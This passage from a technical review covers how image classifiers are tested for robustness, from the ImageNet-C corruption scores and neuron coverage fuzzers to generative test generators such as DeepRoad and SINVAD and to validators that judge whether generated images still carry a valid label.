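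Fog usually does more damage than a change in brightness, so raw error rates would give the hardest corruptions the most weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

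The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

In 2019, ResNet-50, then a standard network, scored 76.7, meaning it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on damaged photographs. On undamaged photographs it made only about 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so damage removed much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score that subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs, and found that robustness in this sense had, if anything, declined since AlexNet. These results showed that progress on a clean test set did not guarantee similar progress on damaged images.

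The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens. It counts how often the prediction changes, usually from one frame to the next. Like the test in VeriVis, this needs no label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer on every frame gets a perfect score.

The assumption that a transformed image keeps its original label is less reliable at level 5, the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of images, leaves out this level because the damage often hides the object. Some of the errors at level 5 therefore come from images that nobody could label.

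### How recent models do

Large models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution (OOD) for such models. Their accuracy on ImageNet-C stays high and drops little as severity rises, and the scores no longer separate good models from better ones.

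Li and colleagues therefore made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with image patches. One large model labelled 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly in a task with 16 classes. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% on the tiled pictures and 24.6% on those covered with patches. Training on the distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained much of the information needed to classify them. People also found the task hard, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions.

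These results measure how well a model copes with something it has never seen, which is not what a developer wants to know about fog. No camera produces a mosaic of unrelated pictures in normal use, so it is not a corner case in the sense used here. If a model handles fog because its training set contained plenty of it, a driver has good reason to trust the model in fog, but that gives little reason to trust it in conditions that were missing from training.

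Ordinary distortions still cause trouble. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found the models' internal features "generally non-robust", and the edits also lowered classification accuracy. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on pictures and their captions, falls visibly once Gaussian noise reaches severity 3.

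Even a change of scale can lower a classifier's accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) compares networks of the same design that were trained differently. On ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and settings, a small conventionally trained network's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 27.1% when the resolution of the same images was raised from 256 to 512 pixels. The accuracy of a network trained to imitate the large DINOv3 model rose from 52.6% to 58.7%.

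Many recent tests use vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 types of corruption and scores models as ImageNet-C does, but with a newer reference model in place of AlexNet. The best model on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. The best result on the harder MMMU-Pro was 85.0%. These figures can't be compared with the 76.7 from 2019 because the tasks and reference model are different.

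Measuring accuracy alone can also miss damage from corruption. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers less reliable. A wrong answer can become right by luck, for instance. They chose pictures on which corruption affects the predictions, so their results show how models go wrong but don't measure how often. This damage matters for a monitor that relies on confidence, even when the model's answer stays the same.

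### What a transformed photograph cannot contain

A transformation can only rearrange or recolour what the camera recorded. It cannot add a new object, so it never tests a classifier on a novel class. It also cannot show a side of a known object that was hidden from the camera. For example, rotating or shearing a picture taken from behind a trailer will not produce the side view that mattered in the Florida crash. The context also stays the same, so a cow photographed in a field is still in the field after the brightness is changed.

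Real conditions also change many things together. Rain makes the road reflect headlights, brings out umbrellas and puts drops on the lens. At dusk the light changes colour and street lamps come on. Subtracting 80 from every pixel in a photo of a sunny afternoon darkens it but leaves the shadows sharp. *DeepTest* uses image-editing filters for rain and fog, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not exactly match real weather, because the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops also matter.

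A test grid that varies brightness, blur and tilt independently will include many combinations that hardly ever occur, and may miss common conditions, such as wet asphalt, for which it has no parameter. This may partly explain why Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often did not carry over to natural ones. Failures under synthetic changes are still worth fixing when the picture is plausible and the label is clearly right, but a classifier that passes all the synthetic tests may still fail on real images, such as those taken on a wet evening.

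## Searching for failures with the network's own activations

Most of the searches described so far change an image and look only at the classifier's answer. A tester who can inspect the network can also see which neurons, the units that each compute one number in a layer, have stayed inactive in every test. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the use of this information in a tool that keeps altering an image until one network disagrees with others trained for the same task. *DeepTest* later used it to choose pairs of transformations.

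### Several models as each other's oracle

DeepXplore starts from unlabelled pictures, so it recognises errors by comparing several networks' answers to the same picture, as Wang and colleagues' oracle does. Engineers had already used this technique, called differential testing, on C compilers and other software. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

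Pei and colleagues think that the networks will rarely all make the same mistake, since developers mostly build and train them independently. But the three networks in each test shared a task and a dataset, so a condition missing from that dataset could mislead all three. The method also needs networks that differ enough. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average.

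### Counting activated neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test image. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ the set of test images,

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Take a network with three neurons and two test images:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
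| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates A and image 2 activates B, so coverage is 2/3. Coverage falls to 1/3 with a threshold of 0.75 and rises to 100% with a threshold of 0. A third image that resembles the first does not increase coverage at any of these thresholds.

This measure is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because the same few lines of arithmetic process every picture. In experiments by Pei and colleagues, ten random inputs ran all the code of every network tested but activated at most about a third of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. The argument for counting activated neurons instead is that each neuron has learned to respond to something different, so an inactive one represents an untested rule.

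### The joint search

DeepXplore looks for disagreement and new coverage together. Suppose that all the networks give a picture $x$ the label $c$. The tool picks one network, $F_j$, to turn against the others, and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. It then tries to increase

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms reward disagreement, the third rewards coverage, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. The search has four steps:

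1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
2. Alter the gradient so that the change to the picture obeys a chosen constraint, such as a uniform change in lighting.
3. Add the altered gradient, times a step size, to the picture.
4. Run all the networks again. If $F_j$ now disagrees with the others, save the picture, record the newly activated neurons and take the next seed. Otherwise, pick an inactive neuron and repeat.

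For example, three networks might give "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92, while the chosen neuron outputs 0. If the third network is the target and $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the values used for images, the objective is 0.90 + 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.93. A few steps later, the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.90 and 0.30 and the neuron's output 0.4, which gives 1.49. If the third network now gives another label a higher probability than "car", the tool has found a disagreement.

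Without the second step, this would be an ordinary adversarial search. Pei and colleagues used three constraints for images. The first allows only brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount, to imitate a change in lighting. The second confines the change to one rectangle, to imitate something blocking the lens. The third allows only adding many tiny dark patches, to imitate dirt.

Some constraints produce more natural images than others. Under the lighting constraint, the gradient only determines whether the image gets brighter or darker, so the search moves through the same settings, at most 511, that VeriVis checks one by one. Under the single-rectangle constraint, the search can fill the rectangle with any pattern that fools the network, so the result is more like the stickers on Eykholt's stop sign than a leaf on the windscreen.

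### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, two of which contained malware rather than images. On a laptop, their tool took about a second on average to find a disagreement. Starting from 2,000 pictures per run and changing only the lighting, it found 827 to 1,968 disagreements for the digit classifiers and 1,969 to 1,996 for the ImageNet classifiers. Its images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random images. Adding 100 of the tool's images, labelled by majority vote, to the training data of three digit classifiers improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding random or adversarial images.

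These results show that the search works, but not that the coverage term helps it. Pei and colleagues ran the digit search three times with the term and three times without:

| Run | Disagreements without the term | With it | Neuron coverage without the term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The term raised coverage by little more than a percentage point and reduced the number of failures found by about a tenth. Pei and colleagues defend it by arguing that the failures were more diverse, and they rightly point out that a raw count can include many versions of one fault. However, they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its original. Since only the lighting could change, a greater distance mostly means a greater change in brightness.

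### Fuzzing guided by coverage

A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps and further alters any input that reaches new code. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied this technique to neural networks, using the network's activations in place of code.

The fuzzer starts with a queue of seeds, which are images that the classifier labels correctly. It picks one, applies a random mutation such as fog or blur, and runs the network on the mutated image. If the label changes, the fuzzer reports a failure. If the label stays the same but the image produces new internal behaviour, the fuzzer adds the image to the queue. Otherwise, it discards the image. The fuzzer then repeats the process. In the three-neuron network, a foggy copy of image 1 that activates B for the first time would go into the queue even though the classifier still labels it correctly.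 The fuzzer might later darken that foggy copy and find that the classifier mislabels it.

Unlike DeepXplore, this loop needs no gradients or second network. The seed's label is the oracle, as with other transformed images, so the mutations must preserve it. The fuzzer's main advantage over a grid is that it can build up a long chain of changes without trying every combination.

### What FuzzInsight measured

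A fuzzer needs a rule for picking seeds and a coverage measure to decide what counts as new behaviour. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared three such rules and seven coverage measures on four datasets, for a total of 84 combinations. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Each run started from every test image that the classifier got right and lasted up to 15,000 iterations.

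The rule for picking seeds strongly affected how many original images led to at least one failure. *TensorFuzz* chooses from the five newest entries in the queue and one random entry. DeepHunter, a later fuzzer, lowers an entry's chance of being picked each time it mutates that entry. Vekariya and colleagues added Equalized Sampling, which stops using an original image once the fuzzer has mutated it or its descendants about 100 times. The share of original images that led to at least one failure was 7.0% with the *TensorFuzz* rule, 64.6% with the DeepHunter rule and 77.6% with Equalized Sampling. Varying the cap from 50 to 250 changed the share by only about one percentage point.

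On SVHN, Equalized Sampling (48.8%) barely beat DeepHunter (48.1%). Vekariya and colleagues suspect that many of the house-number images don't trigger new coverage. The iteration budget may be a simpler explanation, since 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 available seeds if each iteration picks one.

The choice of coverage measure affected running time far more than the outcome. The table compares two measures that track individual neurons with three that use only the features from the last layer. $k$-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range in training into $k$ sections, here 1,500, and counts the sections that the tests reach. LSC and MDSC measure how surprising an image's features are compared with the training features, and LSCD measures the features' average distance from the centre of their class.

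| Measure that guided the fuzzer | Average time per run | Neuron coverage reached on CIFAR-100 | $k$-multisection coverage reached on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 19 hours | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| $k$-multisection | 52 hours | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| LSC | 2.5 hours | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| MDSC | 2.5 hours | 62.4% | 75.4% |
| LSCD | 2.1 hours | 66.2% | 79.8% |

Surprisingly, guiding the search by neuron coverage gave the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven measures on every dataset. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that testers should use the measures that are quick to compute, which seems right for choosing among these seven. But they did not run the fuzzer without coverage guidance, so random mutation with a good rule for picking seeds might do just as well. They also did not compare different sets of mutations.

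Finally, they retrained the classifiers on the failures. Average accuracy on failures from other runs rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on the original test set fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The initial accuracy was low because the fuzzer selected those images for fooling the classifier. Both results also favor the method, because the failures used for testing came from the same original images and the same kinds of mutation as those used for retraining, and those original images belong to the test set used to measure the 0.4-point drop.

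Here too, the seed rule mattered more than the coverage measure. Retraining on failures found with the *TensorFuzz* rule lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test set by 43 percentage points, probably because so many of the failures were variations on a few pictures. Retraining on failures found with Equalized Sampling raised accuracy by about three points.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures?

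Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) published the most thorough critique of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard adversarial attacks to spread activity more evenly over a layer, which raises coverage. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, then checked whether sets with higher coverage were better in three respects.

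| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the predictions cover the classes | 3 | 21 |

"Strong" here means a correlation of at least 0.7. That is a demanding standard, but the measure would also fall short of a looser one. At a threshold of 0.2, its average correlation with fooling the network was 0.09 for one attack and −0.08 for the other.

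The result for classes occurs because some digits activate more neurons than others, and 8 activates the most. When Harel-Canada and colleagues altered a balanced set of digits to raise its coverage by about 40%, the classifier labelled 45% of the images as 8. The search had raised coverage easily, without exploring much.

They also object that the measure ignores combinations. Three neurons have eight patterns of on and off, yet a single image that activates all three gives full coverage. A driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs would reach 100% coverage on a picture containing both, even if it was never tested on a stop sign on an empty road. Many neurons also respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so activating a neuron doesn't show that a particular rule has been tested.

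Another weakness of neuron coverage is that it depends on the activation threshold. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, the original images covered 86% of neurons on average at a threshold of 0, but 1.2% at 0.75. Different thresholds may explain why 25 random inputs reached nearly full coverage in experiments cited by *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), while Pei and colleagues reported that ten inputs left most neurons inactive. The 2019 article also describes failures that remain undiscovered after coverage reaches 100%.

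*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined 210 combinations of network, dataset, coverage measure and test-set size, and also concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection". *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. This is consistent with the results of DeepXplore, which found more disagreements without its coverage term.

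*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises what may be the most serious objection to using neuron coverage for corner cases. Neurons respond to what the network learned in training, so high coverage may only show that the test set has the same gaps as the training set. If no training picture showed a trailer from the side, the network may have no neuron for that view, and a missing neuron cannot lower the coverage.

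Harel-Canada and colleagues also looked at images produced by DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the driving scenes were completely white but kept their original steering labels. Nobody could steer by such an image, so a disagreement between networks about it doesn't reveal a fault. DeepXplore's published algorithm doesn't limit the total change in brightness, so its counts are hard to interpret.

### Replies and other measures

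Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that neuron coverage is a bad target to maximise, not that it is useless. All the failures they studied were adversarial, so the correlations might be different for fog or glare. Their coverage term and the attack also have competing goals for the same pixels. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% with the term at its strongest, but almost any competing goal would probably have lowered it.

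A more basic reply is that coverage does not measure how well a test set reveals faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that a test set made up only of extreme cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary inputs untested. The same is true of ordinary software. This distinction weakens the case against using coverage to record what a tester has tried, and Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, offer a tool that reports several measures for that purpose. However, the distinction does not support using coverage to decide when a classifier is safe.

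Other researchers have tried to count something better:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Boundary coverage | Neurons pushed above or below their range in training |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons pushed above that range |
| Top-$k$ coverage | Neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers where a change of sign in the first changes the sign of the second |

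Boundary coverage is the measure most relevant to corner cases, since it rewards activity that training never produced. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that sign-sign coverage is a stricter requirement than plain neuron coverage. However, a stricter requirement is not necessarily more useful, and the 210 combinations above included the first three measures in the table.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that test sets covering more critical pathways, which are chains of neurons linked to failures, had higher failure rates in every network tested. This is partly expected, because the method uses test outcomes to decide which neurons matter.

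Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, drops thresholds and measures how much neurons' outputs vary, both individually and together. For a single neuron, the score is the variance of its outputs. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower the score. Two images with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The paper that proposed NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images, the score varied by up to 10.4%. The last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total in every network, so the score reflects little of the variation in other layers.

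Some researchers use test measures that don't depend on the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when these are combined with measures based on the network's structure. A network-independent measure also stays the same when a developer retrains the network, whereas neuron coverage has to be recomputed.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging any such measure by its response to real faults or to faults planted in a network on purpose. In their small trial of this approach with 101 deliberately damaged networks, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images exposed 44, and slightly perturbed images that the original network still labelled correctly exposed 46. NLC's inventors had assumed that such perturbed images make a weaker test set.

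## Generative models and whether a generated image is still valid

A coverage-guided search can only combine the changes that a tester has given it, such as fog filters and shifts in brightness. A generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce new images like those in a collection, offers a wider choice. Many such models have two halves. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder $D$ turns a latent vector back into an image. A tester can encode a picture $x$, move its vector by a small amount $\delta$, decode the result and give it to the classifier:

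$$z = E(x), \qquad x' = D(z + \delta)$$

A generative model usually decodes a vector near that of a real digit into something like a digit, while almost any random grid of pixels looks like static. Searching over vectors therefore spends less time on noise than searching over pixels. A single step can also change the shape of a stroke, which adjusting brightness cannot do.

### From sunshine to snow

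In 2018, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepRoad*, used a generative model to change the weather in driving videos. They trained it on sunny frames from a self-driving competition run by the company Udacity, and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. They did not need pictures of the same road in both kinds of weather. The model has a separate encoder and decoder for each kind of weather but only one latent space, so it can encode a frame as sunny and decode it as snowy:

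$$x_{\text{snow}} = D_{\text{snow}}(E_{\text{sun}}(x))$$

Training has three objectives. Each encoder and decoder pair has to reproduce its own images. A frame translated from sun to snow and back has to match the original. A second network learns to distinguish real snow images from generated ones, while the decoder learns to generate images that this network classifies as real. This adversarial training gives generative adversarial networks (GANs) their name.

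DeepRoad generates one snowy frame and one rainy frame from each sunny frame, without any search. Its oracle is the steering angle that the network predicts for the sunny frame. If the angle predicted for a generated frame differs by more than a set tolerance, DeepRoad counts an inconsistency. The table gives the counts for three networks on test videos totaling about 20,800 frames.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
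|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's count in rain is the same at every tolerance, so its angle changed by more than 40 degrees on all 5,279 frames. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test itself may also be a cause, because Autumn steers by the apparent motion between frames, and a generative model that repaints each frame separately may disturb that motion in a way that real rain would not. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the generative model can lose trees or cars. If it removes a car that Autumn was steering around, the angle from the sunny frame is no longer correct for the rainy one.

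### Searching the latent space

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, added a search. Their generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to reproduce images through latent vectors that roughly follow a normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn vector also decodes into a plausible image. The search works like this:

1. Encode a test image $x_0$ and make a population of vectors by adding random noise to $E(x_0)$.
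2. Decode each vector and run the classifier.
3. Reject the images that still get the original label, and rank the others by $\lvert E(x) - E(x_0) \rvert$, their distance from the start.
4. Recombine and slightly alter the closest ones, and repeat.

One generated image was a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. To check that such images lie near the classifier's decision boundary, Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons and measured how much the predictions varied. The variation was 0.75 for the generated digits and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. The search therefore finds images near the boundary, but it has no reliable way to tell whether the classifier has mislabeled them, because neither answer is a mistake if a person can't decide between 4 and 9.

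The method has a better use that doesn't depend on the label of any single image. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a growing share of the 0 and 1 labels swapped, then counted how often the search could turn one of these digits into the other. That success rate rose well before the error rate on the ordinary test set did, so the search exposed a fault in the training data that the test error mostly didn't reveal.

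### One feature at a time

A step in a VAE's latent space usually changes several things at once, so when the classifier fails, it's unclear which change caused the failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) addresses this with StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator has 9,088 adjustable channels. Many of these channels each control a single visible attribute, such as the height of the eyebrows. The paper's tool, Detect, uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's score, then changes them one at a time in the direction that lowers the score.

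The oracle depends on what the channel controls. For a classifier that detects glasses, eyebrows are irrelevant, so moving them should hardly affect the score. Let $F_t$ be the raw score for the target class, before softmax. Chen and colleagues call an irrelevant feature spurious if changing it gives

$$\lvert F_t(x') - F_t(x) \rvert > \tau$$

with $\tau$ set to 40% of the original score. If the channel adds or removes the glasses, the correct label may change too, so a vision-language model labels the new picture. The same model decides which channels are relevant, by majority vote over several pictures.

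Chen and colleagues compared two glasses detectors with nearly equal test accuracy, 99.7% and 99.2%. Of the channels that strongly affected the score, 65% were relevant to glasses in the first detector and only 41% in the second. The first also reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, and the second to face width and lighting. These details are more useful to a developer than a count of failures because they suggest which photographs to collect. But a score can fall by 40% without changing the label, so many of these findings are possible weaknesses rather than misclassifications.

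Chen and colleagues also compared Detect with Mimicry, an earlier tool that mixes the latent vectors of two classes. For glasses, Detect took 1.3 seconds per image and Mimicry took 97. Detect's images also stayed closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42, where 1 means identical. For car detection, Mimicry's images came closer to the decision boundary, possibly because no single feature was enough to confuse the detector.

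### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Such models can draw complex scenes in fine detail, but they are slow and hard to steer. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, leave the diffusion model itself unchanged and attach a trainable copy of some of its parts. The connection has zero strength at first, so the initial picture is simply the model's own idea of, say, a pizza. Their method, HyNeA, then adjusts the attached network separately for each picture to reduce

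$$\lVert X' - X \rVert_F - \log p_t(X')$$

where $X$ is the initial picture, $X'$ is the current one and $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong class $t$. The first term keeps the pixels close to the original, and the second pulls the classifier towards the wrong answer. The method stops when the label changes. The oracle is the class that the diffusion model set out to draw, on the assumption that the picture still shows it.

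Weissl and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ten ImageNet classes for each of three classifiers, and every picture caused an error. HyNeA ran the classifier 17 to 25 times per picture on average, and Mimicry about 2,500 times. The difference in time was much smaller (64 to 98 seconds for HyNeA and 109 to 121 for Mimicry) because computing gradients through every step of the diffusion process is slow.

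In a survey, 20 people also judged whether the original object was still there. The share of yes answers was 78.7% for HyNeA's pictures, 46.3% for those from GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool, and 28.7% for Mimicry's. The survey was small and included only four pictures from GIFTbench, but the gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is large. Even for HyNeA, about a fifth of the answers did not confirm that the picture showed a real failure.

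HyNeA also resembles an adversarial attack, since it follows the classifier's gradient and rewards small pixel changes. Some of its images may therefore be natural-looking adversarial examples. Testing whether the error persists after a slight blur would help separate these from corner cases.

### How often people recognise the result

A classifier's failure on an unrecognisable image is weak evidence of how it will perform in use, because the image has no correct label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image need not be realistic, since an edited photograph of a dog may look absurd and still obviously show a dog.

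Riccio and Tonella collected misclassified images from five generators and had 220 people judge them, two per image. They discarded the images on which the two disagreed. All the digit images started from a 5. The table shows the share of images that people found valid and, of those, the share that still showed a 5.

| Generator | Handwritten digits: valid | Still a 5 | House numbers: valid | Still a 5 |
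|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz (adds slight pixel noise) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations (alters a generative model's early layers) | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus (bends the digit's outline) | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The two judges agreed on 74 of SINVAD's 100 house-number images and found 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed the original digit, a 5. In most of the others, the classifier may well have been right, since the image now showed a different digit. A tester who trusted the original label would have reported 100 errors and then perhaps retrained the classifier on dozens of wrong labels. Generative models are especially prone to this problem because they are good at turning one plausible digit into another.

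### Automated validators

Paying two people to look at every image is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Most automated validators measure how far an image is from the classifier's training data, in one of three ways:

| Type | Score | An image is invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert$ | An autoencoder trained on valid images reproduces it badly |
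| Density | $\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ | Its pixels are improbable, given the pixels before them |
| Feature distance | $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert$, or the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image | Its internal features $\phi(x)$ lie far from those of valid images |

Each type also needs a threshold. SelfOracle, a reconstruction validator, fits a curve to the errors on training images and sets the threshold from a false alarm rate the tester picks. DAIV, also a reconstruction validator, uses a second dataset of images known to be invalid, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and sets the threshold that best separates the two sets, so its results depend on which invalid images the tester chose.

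Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) compared four validators with human judgement in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*. They used SINVAD, DLFuzz and three versions of DeepXplore to generate images from 100 digits and 100 driving scenes. The table gives the share of images for which each validator's result matched human judgement. The last row, calculated from the published counts, gives the score for accepting every image.

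| Validator | Type | Digits | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Density | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | Reconstruction | 51% | 60% |
| DeepSVDD | Feature distance | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | Feature distance | 72% | 72% |
| Accept everything | None | 84% | 75% |

Zhang, Keung and colleagues recommend feature distance for complex images, and it was clearly the best of the three types. But none of the four validators was more accurate than accepting every digit, and only DeepSVDD was more accurate than accepting every driving scene, by two points. Accepting everything filters out nothing but still scores high when most images are valid, so plain accuracy is a poor measure in that case. The comparison also shows that these validators reject many valid images.

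The validators rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, although people found 92% of them valid. It probably did so because slight noise makes individual pixels improbable without hiding the digit. DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all of SINVAD's driving scenes, although people rejected every one as too blurred. An autoencoder had produced those scenes, and blurred images are easy for another autoencoder to reproduce.

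Zhang, Keung and colleagues also built the validator's score into the generator's search, to find images that were both misclassified and close to the training data. The largest rise in the share of images that people found valid was ten percentage points, from 75% to 85%, for driving scenes with altered lighting. In several other cases the share was already at or near 100%.

### Learning validity from people

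An alternative is to train a validator directly on human judgements. In 2026, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues did this in *DEEPNAQQAL*, using the images from Riccio and Tonella's study and 480 new ImageNet pictures that another 96 people judged. DeepNaqqal starts with VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet. It keeps the layers that compute features fixed and trains a new final part to classify images as valid or invalid.

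Invalid images are scarce, so DeepNaqqal creates more training examples by slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring existing images until each combination of generator and verdict has enough examples. It keeps a new image only if the classifier under test still misclassifies it, because those are the images the validator will have to judge. Maryam and colleagues trained on 70% of the original images and used the rest to compare DeepNaqqal with six other validators. Three were multimodal language models, including GPT-5.1, which judged each image using a written definition of validity.

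| Validator | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal agreed with people about which images were valid most often on all three datasets. Its lead is less impressive because a validator that accepted every image would score about 96% on the digits and 81% on the house numbers, by Riccio and Tonella's counts. Those counts include only 19 invalid digits, 18 of them from DeepXplore, so the test portion can have contained only about six. On ImageNet, DAIV scored 94.7%, and it had accepted every ImageNet picture in the earlier study, which suggests that accepting every image would do well there too.

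A tester with a new generator would have no human labels for its images. Maryam and colleagues simulated this by leaving one generator's images out of the training data and testing on them. Averaged over the generators, DeepNaqqal scored 96.0% on digits and 81.9% on house numbers, about the same as accepting every image. It did better than accepting every image on DeepJanus's house numbers (74% against 61%) but worse on DLFuzz's (85% against 96%).

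Accuracy also fell by only one to three points when DeepNaqqal was trained on a tenth of the images, but this is less surprising when most of the answers are "valid". Every image started as a 5 or a pizza, so these results don't show that the validator would recognise a valid 3 or a valid bus. Learning from people still seems the right approach, because it aims directly at recognisability, but it needs many more invalid examples and a measure of how many it catches.

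### When the filter removes the corner cases

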